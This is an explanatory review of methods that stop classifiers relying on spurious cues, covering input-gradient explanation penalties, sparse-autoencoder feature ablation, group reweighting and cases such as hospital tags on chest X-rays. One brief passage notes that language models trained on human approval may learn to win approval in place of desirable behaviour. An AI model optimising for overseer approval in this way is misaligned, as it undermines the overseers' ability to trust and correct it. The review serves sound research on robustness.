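# Explanation-guided and feature-level training against unwanted reliance

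## What unwanted reliance is and what a human judgement adds

Explanation-guided training and feature-level editing both aim to stop a machine-learning model from using information that its designers consider irrelevant to the task. Both start with a person judging which information is irrelevant. In explanation-guided training, the person marks parts of the input, such as a coloured patch beside a skin lesion, and training discourages the model from responding to them. In feature-level editing, the person inspects the model's internal components and switches off the ones that carry the irrelevant information.

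Such methods are needed because of how models learn. Training adjusts a classifier's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples, and anything in the input that predicts the label can help with that. An *unwanted cue* (also called a spurious feature or shortcut) is a signal in the input that predicts the training label but that the designers do not want the model to use. The *core signal* is the part of the input that should decide the answer. *Reliance* on the cue is how much the output changes when only the cue changes. For instance, a skin-cancer classifier relies on the patch if pasting one into an otherwise unchanged photograph changes its prediction.

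### Asthma and hospital tags

A much-cited case, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, here a patient who died, above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) But a less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

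In the data, asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked so well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would send home people who needed that care.

The team gave up on the neural networks, although nobody had seen the asthma rule inside one. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found it, the networks surely had too. They knew several ways to repair this, such as deleting the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell which other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), an early paper on training models through their explanations, uses the case as motivation. It gives the predicted outcome as hospital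 readmission, whereas Caruana and colleagues give death.

The other standard example concerns chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 of them from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's when each was tested separately. Much of the joint score probably came from telling the hospitals apart. On images from the third system, in Indiana, the network scored 0.815.

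Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps of its decisions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, and later papers call such markers "hospital tags". The evidence is a little weaker than later accounts suggest, because the token showed up in the network that identified hospitals and not in the one that diagnosed pneumonia. The network also didn't need the token. In an NIH image divided into 49 regions, about 36 on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Someone who marks the token as irrelevant has therefore marked only one of the many parts of the image that reveal the hospital.

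### Why training data can leave the rule open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) separates two things that can go wrong here. In the first, the cue improves accuracy on data like the training data. The asthma rule and the ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions are both examples. The doctor who drew the ink may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate possible predictor on such photographs has to use the ink. Selecting models by their accuracy on held-out data from the same source then favours the ones that rely on the cue.

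In other settings the core signal would be enough, but the data don't distinguish it from the cue. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Which predictor it returns may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and the predictors can behave very differently once the data change. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

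Ross and colleagues illustrated the problem with a dataset of 5×5-pixel images. In every image of one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. In the other class, neither condition held, so either condition alone was enough to classify every image correctly. Each time they restarted training, the network learned to use the corners, and no labelled image in the dataset could have provided evidence against that rule.

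If the cue adds real accuracy, removing the reliance must lower the score on data that resemble the training set, and the designers have to accept that. If the pipeline is merely underspecified, removing the reliance could in principle leave that score unchanged. In either case, the labels don't show which rule the designers intended. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes such signals as a problem because nobody intended them, however well they predict the label.

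Current systems also show unwanted reliance. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained with reinforcement learning to choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. In training, factual questions had a particular piece of formatting and usually required a search, while mathematical questions required code. When the researchers appended the same formatting to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web.

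### Groups, and a thousand invented images

Researchers usually measure and act on this kind of reliance by dividing the data into groups. A *group* consists of the examples that share a label and a value of the cue, and a *group label* is an annotation that records which group an example belongs to. For example, a training set might hold 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, half benign and half cancerous, with a coloured patch beside most of the benign ones. A model could ignore the lesion and answer "benign" whenever it detects a patch.

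| Group | Images | Accuracy of the patch-only model | Images in a second version of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch | 475 | 100% | 500 |
| Benign, no patch | 25 | 0% | 0 |
| Cancerous, patch | 25 | 0% | 0 |
| Cancerous, no patch | 475 | 100% | 500 |

The model gets 950 of the 1,000 images right, so its average accuracy is 95%. Its accuracy on the group where it does worst, called *worst-group accuracy*, is 0%. The 50 images in the two small groups are the *disambiguating data*, which are labelled examples in which the cue and the core signal point to different answers.

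Real models are rarely this extreme, but they show the same pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% for the combination of bird type and background on which it did worst.

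With group labels one can do something about this. The plainest remedy is to give each group a weight $w_g$ and minimize

$$\sum_g w_g \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$. In the invented set, counting each of the 50 disambiguating images 19 times gives all four groups equal say. The patch-only model then scores 50%, no better than a coin, while a model that reads the lesion correctly still scores 100%. Sagawa and colleagues go further and minimize the loss of whichever group is currently worst. On the bird images, and with training cut short so that the network could not memorize the rare examples, this raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, at an average of 93.2%. The price is a group label on every training example. That remains the usual price: *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares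 a range of correction methods, and all but one of them need group labels.

### Scarce and absent disambiguating data

In the second version of the set, shown in the last column of the table, every benign image has a patch and no cancerous image has one. The two small groups are therefore empty, and their inner sums are zero whatever the weights. The patch-only model and the lesion-reading model are both right on every image in the other two groups, so neither reweighting those groups nor minimizing the worst group's loss can favour one model over the other. The group labels are also redundant, because the diagnosis already determines whether there is a patch. Worst-group accuracy would not distinguish the models either, since both would score 100% on held-out images from the same source.

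*Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (Marks, 2024) describes the general problem of telling apart two classifiers that give the same outputs. Classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ are behaviorally identical on a distribution of inputs if $C_1(x) = C_2(x)$ for every input $x$ drawn from it. Comparing only their outputs on these inputs cannot distinguish them, so one has to look at how each arrives at its answer.

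Scarce disambiguating data is easily confused with absent disambiguating data, and the two X-ray literatures each illustrate one of these problems. Zech and colleagues had many images that went against the link between hospital and disease, including roughly 27,900 Mount Sinai images without pneumonia and 1,353 NIH images with it, so they could draw training sets in which the hospital predicted the disease strongly or not at all. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on the Indiana images. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUCs were 0.739 and 0.732. The Indiana figures are rough because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap nearly closed once the hospital no longer predicted the disease.

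In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) observed that many developers of early detection systems had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections matched the diagnosis without exception. They trained networks on data of this kind and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere. To measure reliance directly, they swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image. This shifted the predictions towards the class in which each marker was more common, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. One popular family of remedies trains a model to be unable to distinguish the data sources, but that cannot work here because the source and the diagnosis coincide.

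Better data would solve the problem, but people often cannot get them. Caruana and colleagues point out that withholding or randomizing care to collect unbiased records is usually unethical. Marks and colleagues raise a different obstacle for language models trained on human approval. On every example people can check, the overseer may approve exactly when the behaviour is desirable, and then no labelled example separates approval from desirability.

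### What a person can add

Someone who looks at the 1,000 photographs in the second set knows at once that a coloured patch has nothing to do with cancer. Neither the labels nor the group labels contain this knowledge, so someone has to write it down in a form that can affect a model.

One form of human judgement is a *mask*, which marks the input regions, pixels or words that a person judges irrelevant in each example. Ross and colleagues write it as a table of zeros and ones, where a one means that input dimension $d$ should not matter for the $n$th example. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, give the example of a hospital tag on a chest X-ray, which a person might mark as irrelevant.

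A mask is useful only with a measure of how much the model responds to each part of the input. An *attribution* is a score for each part that is meant to measure this. The simplest attribution is the *input gradient*, the derivative of the output with respect to each input dimension. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the predicted probability of cancer by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is about 0.2. The first family of methods adds an *explanation penalty* to the training loss, a term that grows with the size of the attribution inside the mask. This term penalizes sensitivity to the patch even if the patch never leads the model to a wrong answer.

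The other form of judgement concerns the inside of the model. A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, its activations, and single entries in those lists seldom have a meaning that a person can read. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an additional network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few learned directions. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

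$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}),$$

where the $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the directions, the coefficients $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ are mostly zero for any one input, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is whatever the sum fails to capture. Each direction is a *latent feature*. People guess what a latent feature stands for mainly by reading the inputs that activate it most; in a model that sorts biographies by profession, some respond to language associated with women. *Ablation* sets a latent feature to zero or to its average value, so that it no longer carries information about the example. The second family of methods ablates the latent features that a person judges spurious, as Marks and colleagues do in a procedure they call SHIFT.

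A person has to draw masks on many examples, unless software can find the cue automatically, and masks only work if the cue has a location. A mask can isolate a metal token on an X-ray, but not a faint difference in image processing spread over the whole image. A person judges a latent feature only once for the whole dataset, and the cue can be spread over the input. However, this only works if the autoencoder has isolated the cue and the person recognizes it.

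The value of either kind of judgement depends on whether a judgement about features can replace group labels, especially when the disambiguating groups are empty and group labels can't help, and on whether training removes the reliance itself. An explanation penalty lowers an attribution, and an ablation silences latent features that somebody picked out, but the designers wanted the output to stay the same whether or not the patch is present. The treated model might meet that standard, or it might still use the patch in a way that the chosen explanation no longer shows.

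## Finding the cue and marking it as irrelevant

Every method in both families requires someone to first suspect that a particular cue affects the model. People draw a mask over a hospital tag only if they already think the tag might matter, and in the pneumonia project of the 1990s, researchers questioned the role of asthma only after examining a second, readable model. The usual advice is to look for problems in explanations of the trained model, for instance by displaying an attribution as a heatmap and checking whether the bright areas lie where a doctor would look.

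### Whether explanations reveal an unknown cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this advice with planted cues. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to the training images of one class only. The cue was a text tag like those on hospital X-rays, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To measure a model's reliance on the cue directly, they took images that lacked it and that the model assigned to other classes, added the cue, and recorded how often the prediction switched to the class that had carried it in training. They classed a model as spurious if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

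They then used six methods to explain the spurious and the normal models, and compared the results. Four were attribution methods, including the plain input gradient. The fifth, TCAV, estimates how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines in advance. The sixth ranks the training images by their influence on a given prediction.

If the user knows about the tag and picks images that contain it, the heatmaps do highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each heatmap's similarity to an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The spurious hand X-ray models scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the attribution method, but the normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, the input gradients of the normal model matched the tag slightly better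 than those of the spurious model (0.76 against 0.71). A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. With the blurred background, none of the attribution methods worked reliably, even though the experimenters knew what to look for.

To simulate a user who doesn't know the cue, they compared the spurious model's heatmaps with the normal model's on images without the cue. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by their rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. But a practitioner usually has only one model. Without a normal model for comparison, she can't tell that its heatmaps are unusual, and they can't highlight a cue that isn't in the images.

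The same team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with one kind of explanation or with none, and rated how likely they would be to recommend the classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible cues but did not tell the other. The table gives the median ratings.

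| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who were not warned about the cues, those who saw an explanation rated the spurious model 3, and those who saw none rated it 4. The explanations made people a little more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they did not reject the model. Only people who knew about the cues and also had TCAV scores rejected it, and TCAV can only test a concept that somebody has already thought of. The participants were judging dog breeds, so a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better, though her heatmaps would have the weaknesses described above.

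In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They replaced the human user with a classifier that receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a clean model. For each planted cue (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models on computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

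With heatmaps, the classifier reached 72% to 83% accuracy on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, its accuracy was at least 98% even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes that had never carried it. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing obviously wrong in those heatmaps.

This fits the low similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues measured and is good evidence that a cue leaves traces throughout a model's explanations. But I don't think it answers their main point.

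The classifier was trained on 70 models with the same cue it was meant to detect, and anyone who can train such models already knows the cue. It also classifies the whole model without locating the cue, so its output can't be used to draw a mask. A stronger test would be to train the classifier on models with squares and stripes and apply it to models with noise.

For now, suspicions mostly have to come from sources other than explanations. These can include knowledge of how people collected the data, or the procedure of Ross and colleagues, who train a model repeatedly to expose alternative rules. Explanations are more useful for checking a suspicion about a visible cue, but a direct test of reliance, such as pasting the tag into other images, gives a clearer answer.

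### What a marking can express

A person who suspects a cue can mark it in several ways. In an image, a pixel mask is the most exact, while a box is quicker to draw but includes some of the surroundings. In text, annotators usually highlight the words that justify the label. These words are called a *rationale*, and training treats the rest as less important. Across the datasets in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), rationales cover from 46% of the words in film reviews to 1% in a task about grammatical phrases.

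The easiest way to mark a cue is to write one rule for a whole class or dataset. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in the training data and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. A list of those two words is enough to mark the planted cue in all 25,000 training reviews.

Some of these forms mark the cue and others mark the core signal, and the choice matters when there may be cues that nobody has noticed. An annotator who outlines the skin lesion and declares everything outside it irrelevant has also marked the coloured patch, even without having seen one. This avoids part of the problem that Adebayo and colleagues found. However, the annotator must know where the core signal ends, and training also suppresses any surroundings that legitimately help with the diagnosis.

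Neither choice helps if the cue and the core signal occupy the same pixels. Suppose the cancerous lesions in a training set came from a clinic whose camera gives pictures a slightly warmer colour. The colour cast covers both the lesion and the skin around it. A mask over the whole image would mark the lesion as irrelevant too, and a mask over the surroundings would leave the cast visible on the lesion. The annotator wants the model to use the lesion's shape and ignore its tint, but a mask only records locations. The noise that Cardozo and colleagues spread over every pixel is a cue of this kind, and the identity of the hospital in the X-rays of Zech and colleagues largely is too. Text has a similar problem. An annotator can mask the word "she" in a biography, but a first name or a women's college may still reveal the person's gender.

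Marking only some of the cues can also do harm. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge an earlier finding that when a dataset contains several cues, a model that learns to ignore some of them may rely more on the others. They regard this as a problem of finding the cues and drawing the masks, which is fair, but it means their method can only be as good as the list of cues it is given.

### One human judgement for many images

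Drawing a mask for every image is slow, and the people who can do it for medical images are expensive. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) reduces the work for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, by asking people about neurons instead of images. For a neuron that contributes to the prediction of a class, people looked at a few of the images that activated it most strongly and decided whether it responded to part of the object or to something that tends to appear with the object. The neuron's activation map then served as a soft mask on many other images of that class, without further human work. Ghitu and colleagues used 5,000 of these images and their masks to fine-tune a classifier.

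The human judgement here is similar to judging latent features in feature-level editing, but the result is a marking of pixels. People can only judge what some neuron in the chosen network responds to, and there is no correct way to judge a neuron that responds to the object and its surroundings together.

More recent work leaves the image-by-image judgement to software. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues ask a medical or industrial expert only for a short description of how to recognize each class. Their procedure takes a trained model and selects the training images on which it is most certain. They reason that cues are easier to learn than the core signal, so high certainty suggests that an image contains a cue. On knee X-rays with planted hospital tags, 56% of the images selected this way contained a tag, compared with 25% of random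 ones.

For each selected image, the procedure computes an attribution $\Phi_i$ for every pixel $i$ and keeps the positive part, $\Phi_i^+ = \max(\Phi_i, 0)$. It divides this by its sum over the image, which gives a distribution over pixels, and fits a mixture of several Gaussians to that distribution. Every pixel then belongs to the cluster that most probably produced it. A vision-language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) receives the image, the clusters, the correct label and the expert's description, and reasons about whether each cluster covers something relevant. A second call turns the reasoning into a verdict $R_j$, equal to 1 if cluster $j$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The mask is

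$$A = \sum_j R_j \,\mathbf{1}[C = j],$$

where $C$ gives the cluster of each pixel. Fine-tuning then uses the explanation penalty of Ross and colleagues with this mask.

The expert describes the core signal and may know nothing about the cue. On the skin-lesion photographs, the software marked everything outside the lesion, including shadows and reflections that nobody had mentioned. On the knee X-rays, it could not identify which part of the knee matters, so it marked only the clusters that contained a tag.

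On the knee X-rays, 87% of the clusters that GPT-4o flagged contained part of the tag, and worst-group accuracy rose by 16 percentage points. The figures were 100% and 20 points with GPT-5, and 42% and 9 points with the small GPT-4o-mini. The percentages of correct flags don't account for tags that the software failed to flag. Eighteen people with a data-science background agreed with its choice of clusters in 88% of cases.

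The clusters come from an attribution, so the software mainly examines areas that the attribution has already highlighted. If the attribution misses a cue, as often happened with the blurred backgrounds used by Adebayo and colleagues, the language model may never get a cluster that isolates it, however good the model is. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that the core signal and the cue are not always spatially separable, and that experts may recognize a class by intuition and struggle to describe how.

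R4RR, the method in Yang (2026), *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, requires even less human input. A person writes one list of words for the object and another for its surroundings. A system built on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, uses these lists to map the relevant region in each training image, and the classifier learns to draw its evidence from that region.

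For the bird photographs of Sagawa and colleagues, the object word is "bird", and the other list contains ordinary scenery such as shorelines and vegetation. Yang used a version in which every training image had the expected background, so the training set contained no disambiguating data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% with standard training to 84.8%, a striking gain from one word and a list of scenery. But disambiguating data still played a part, because Yang chose the training settings by their performance on a validation set that contained both kinds of bird equally often on both backgrounds.

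The word lists can also include prior knowledge of the cue. DecoyMNIST, a benchmark from Ross and colleagues, has handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner, and in the training images the shade of the patch indicates the digit. Yang's list of background words for this dataset includes "corner" and "patch". Someone who didn't know about the patch would have had little reason to list those words, so the 95.8% worst-group accuracy on this dataset doesn't show that the method can handle an unknown cue.

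### Segmentation without a judgement

One can also skip the description and take masks from a general segmentation model. The best known is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines the things in an image without information about the task. Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, show a SAM mask that covers the surroundings of some dogs but leaves out the dogs. When Koebler and colleagues tried SAM in place of their clusters, it often put the hospital tag and parts of the knee into the same segment, so no verdict on the segment could be right. The gain in worst-group accuracy fell from 16 points to 11, although the language model's verdicts were as accurate as before.

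Hong and colleagues measured the quality of SAM's masks by blurring everything outside them and giving the images to classifiers that had already finished training. All five classifiers did better with masks from a small network that Hong and colleagues had trained for the purpose. The comparison favours their network, because its training rewards it for exactly this. If $M(x)$ is the mask for image $x$ and $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label, training pushes

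$$f_y\big(x \odot M(x)\big) - f_y\big(x \odot (1 - M(x))\big)$$

towards 1, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The classifier should be confident when it sees only the region inside the mask, and should lose that confidence when it sees only the rest. Additional terms keep the mask small and smooth.

In this method, no person marks what the classifier should use, and the mask records what it already uses. This is a serious gap when the problem is unwanted cues. In the invented skin-lesion set, every benign image has a patch. A classifier that has learned to detect the patch is confident when it sees the patch and less confident without it, so the best small mask for a benign image is one around the patch. That mask would mark the patch as relevant, and training the classifier to agree with it would strengthen the classifier's reliance on the patch.

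### How many markings, and how exact

Ghitu and colleagues studied what happens when masks are scarce or wrong. Their training objective, R4 (unrelated to Yang's R4RR), penalizes the gradient throughout a neighbourhood of each training image. They report that it can counter the reliance with masks on only 20% of the training examples. In one experiment on DecoyMNIST, they kept the images fixed and removed more and more of the masks. The strictest version of R4 kept its worst-group accuracy until no masks were left, while the original penalty of Ross and colleagues and the perturbation method of Heo and colleagues deteriorated quickly.

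The 20% figure applies to only one objective and shouldn't serve as a general rule for how many masks to draw. DecoyMNIST is also an easy case because the patch looks much the same in every image and always sits in a corner, so what the model learns from the masked images carries over to the others. Even there, masking 20% of the 60,000 training images takes 12,000 masks. On the skin-lesion data, R4 improved worst-group accuracy with masks for fewer than half of the images, but this may not show that it works when masks are missing. Only the benign images with a patch have masks, and the benign images without one have nothing to mark.

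In a further experiment, Ghitu and colleagues degraded the masks by moving them far from the patch, shifting them slightly, shrinking them, or enlarging them. Enlarging did the most harm because an enlarged mask also covers part of the core signal. Shrinking had almost no effect. They conclude that practitioners should care more about the quality of masks than their number.

It is a little surprising that small masks do no harm, because the uncovered part of a patch has the same shade as the rest and could still reveal the digit. This result may depend on R4 or on the particular datasets, and it may well not hold for cues spread over much of the image.

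Yang's results suggest that whether the errors follow a pattern also matters. Inverting the maps of 15% of the training images, so that they pointed at the background, lowered worst-group accuracy on the fully biased bird photographs only from 84.8% to 84.0%, presumably because the correct maps outweighed the wrong ones. Yang warns that a classifier may well learn the map-making system's systematic errors. Errors are likely to be systematic when a single piece of software marks every image.

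For text, Kamp and colleagues studied which rationales help a model learn. They trained four small language models on 14 classification tasks from six datasets, adding a loss term that pushes the last layer's attention towards the words each rationale highlights. (Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the model's internal representation of the others.) Average performance improved on six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model, but many of the improvements were too unstable across three training runs to be reliable. The clearest improvement came when BERT, a widely used model from 2018, had to recognize arguments about topics absent from the training data. Its score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

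One might hope to predict which rationales will help by measuring their *sufficiency*, which compares the model's confidence on the whole text with its confidence on the highlighted words alone. For a text $x$ with rationale $r$ it is

$$\mathrm{suff}(x) = \mathcal{M}(x)_j - \mathcal{M}(r)_j ,$$

where $\mathcal{M}(\cdot)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$. A value near zero means that the rationale is enough by itself. If sufficient rationales were the useful ones, low values should go with larger gains from training on them. Kamp and colleagues found no reliable relation of this kind across datasets. Within datasets, the texts with the highest values tended to be the ones that models classified correctly, which is the opposite of what they had expected. They conclude that sufficiency mostly reflects how the surrounding words interact with the rationale, and that it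 is a poor guide to which markings are worth having.

They also compared two ways of combining several annotators' highlights in a dataset of hateful posts. Keeping every word that at least one annotator highlighted mostly worked better than keeping only the words they all highlighted. This is consistent with the advice to draw tight masks, because masks mark what is irrelevant while rationales mark what is relevant, so a tighter mask and a more generous rationale both leave less of the input for training to suppress. In both studies, marking too much of the input as irrelevant did more harm than marking too little.

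## Penalizing input gradients on regions marked irrelevant

The explanation penalty of Ross and colleagues uses the input gradient, and most later penalties follow the same plan with a different attribution.

### The loss

For $N$ examples, $D$ input dimensions and $K$ classes, Ross and colleagues minimize

$$
-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}
\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^{2}
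\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .
$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. The term shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the correct class.

The second term, the explanation penalty, sums the log-probabilities of all the classes, takes the derivative with respect to each input dimension, keeps only the dimensions where the mask $A_{nd}$ is 1, and squares the result. In a photograph of a benign lesion with a patch beside it, the mask is 1 on the patch, so the loss rises if brightening those pixels would change that sum. A photograph without a mask adds nothing to this term.

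The third term keeps the model's parameters $\theta_i$ small, a common precaution against overfitting. The multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the second and third terms.

One could instead reward large gradients on the core signal. Ross and colleagues decided against this because the gradient on a relevant pixel often should be small. If a lesion is obviously cancerous, slightly changing one of its pixels should hardly affect the prediction. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be in less obvious cases, whereas the gradient on an irrelevant pixel should always be zero.

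They also preferred a penalty over deleting the marked pixels, because human masks can be imprecise and a penalty still lets the model use a pixel that someone marked by mistake. The mask can differ between examples, so a person can mark a region as irrelevant in one image but not in another.

If the mask is 1 everywhere, the penalty makes the model less sensitive to its whole input. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that this can improve generalization without any human judgement. An explanation penalty might therefore help for reasons unrelated to where the person drew the mask, and a good experiment has to rule this out.

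### One step by hand

The numbers below are not from Ross and colleagues, but they follow directly from the formula. Take a logistic model with two classes that gives the correct class the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2c+s)}},$$

where $c$ is the brightness of the patch and $s$ collects everything else in the image. The weight on the cue is 2. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $c$ is $2(1-p)$, and the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-2p$. Their sum is $2(1-2p)$. At $p=0.9$ this is $-1.6$, and its square, the penalty before multiplication by $\lambda_1$, is 2.56.

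| Weight on the cue | Probability of the correct class | Penalty before $\lambda_1$ | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.56 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |

Training can reduce the penalty from 2.56 to 0.64 either by halving the weight on the patch, as the designers want, or by keeping the weight and making the model less confident. The first option gives a lower cross-entropy, but only if the rest of the image can keep the probability at 0.9. If the model has not learned to use the lesion, relying less on the patch also lowers its confidence.

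In the last row, $p=0.5$ and the penalty is zero however large the weight is, even though this is the decision boundary, where a small change to the patch is enough to flip the prediction. By contrast, the gradient of the probability is $2p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.5 on the boundary and falls to 0.18 at $p=0.9$. Ross and colleagues tried different forms and found that penalizing the log-probabilities worked best in practice. Summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

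In a logistic model, the zero at the boundary does little harm because every example shares the same weight, and the penalty on confidently classified examples will shrink that weight. A deep network can be insensitive to the patch at one input and sensitive to it at another, so small gradients at the training images don't guarantee small gradients elsewhere.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

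Practitioners usually choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. This fails when the validation data contain the same cue as the training data, because the search may then favour a penalty too weak to reduce the model's reliance on that cue.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are roughly equal. In their experiments, test accuracy was highest when the two terms had similar magnitudes at the start of training, and an error of a factor of ten made little difference. They mostly used $\lambda_1=1000$. A weight this large is reasonable because an untrained network tends to give all classes similar probabilities, which makes the penalty close to zero.

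If $\lambda_1$ is much too high, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the model does no better than random guessing. As the table shows, a model that answers 0.5 for every image has no penalty, so a strong enough penalty gives this constant answer the lowest total loss.

The rule needs no examples without the cue, which is a great advantage, but the evidence for it comes from a few small problems, and later researchers have not treated the matter as settled. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, object that penalties of this kind need careful tuning on data from a different distribution, which the designers may not have. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* kept the cue in its small validation sets by design and found that having too few disambiguating examples made the choice of settings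 unreliable. The methods it compared included RR-ClArC, a relative of the Ross penalty that penalizes sensitivity to a direction in the model's internal activations, but not the Ross penalty itself or the equal-size rule, so it does not show how well the rule works under those conditions.

### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues used the same small network throughout, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. They tested the penalty on three datasets in which they had planted a cue.

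The first, Toy Color, was the set of 5×5-pixel images on which the network had always learned to use the corners. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the rule based on the top-middle pixels. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 when they put annotated examples in every training batch. A batch held 256 examples, so if 50 annotated ones were scattered at random among roughly 20,000, the average batch would contain fewer than one, and many updates would not include the penalty.

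The network switched rules gradually, using a mixture of both over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of masks. A penalty can therefore reduce reliance on a cue without removing it.

Masks also affected how much data the network needed. With everything except the corners marked as irrelevant, it reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. But marking only the corners as irrelevant reduced accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-middle rule is harder to learn because the corners can match in only 4 ways, while the three top-middle pixels can all differ in 24. An unwanted cue is often easier to learn than the core signal, so penalizing it may increase the amount of data needed.

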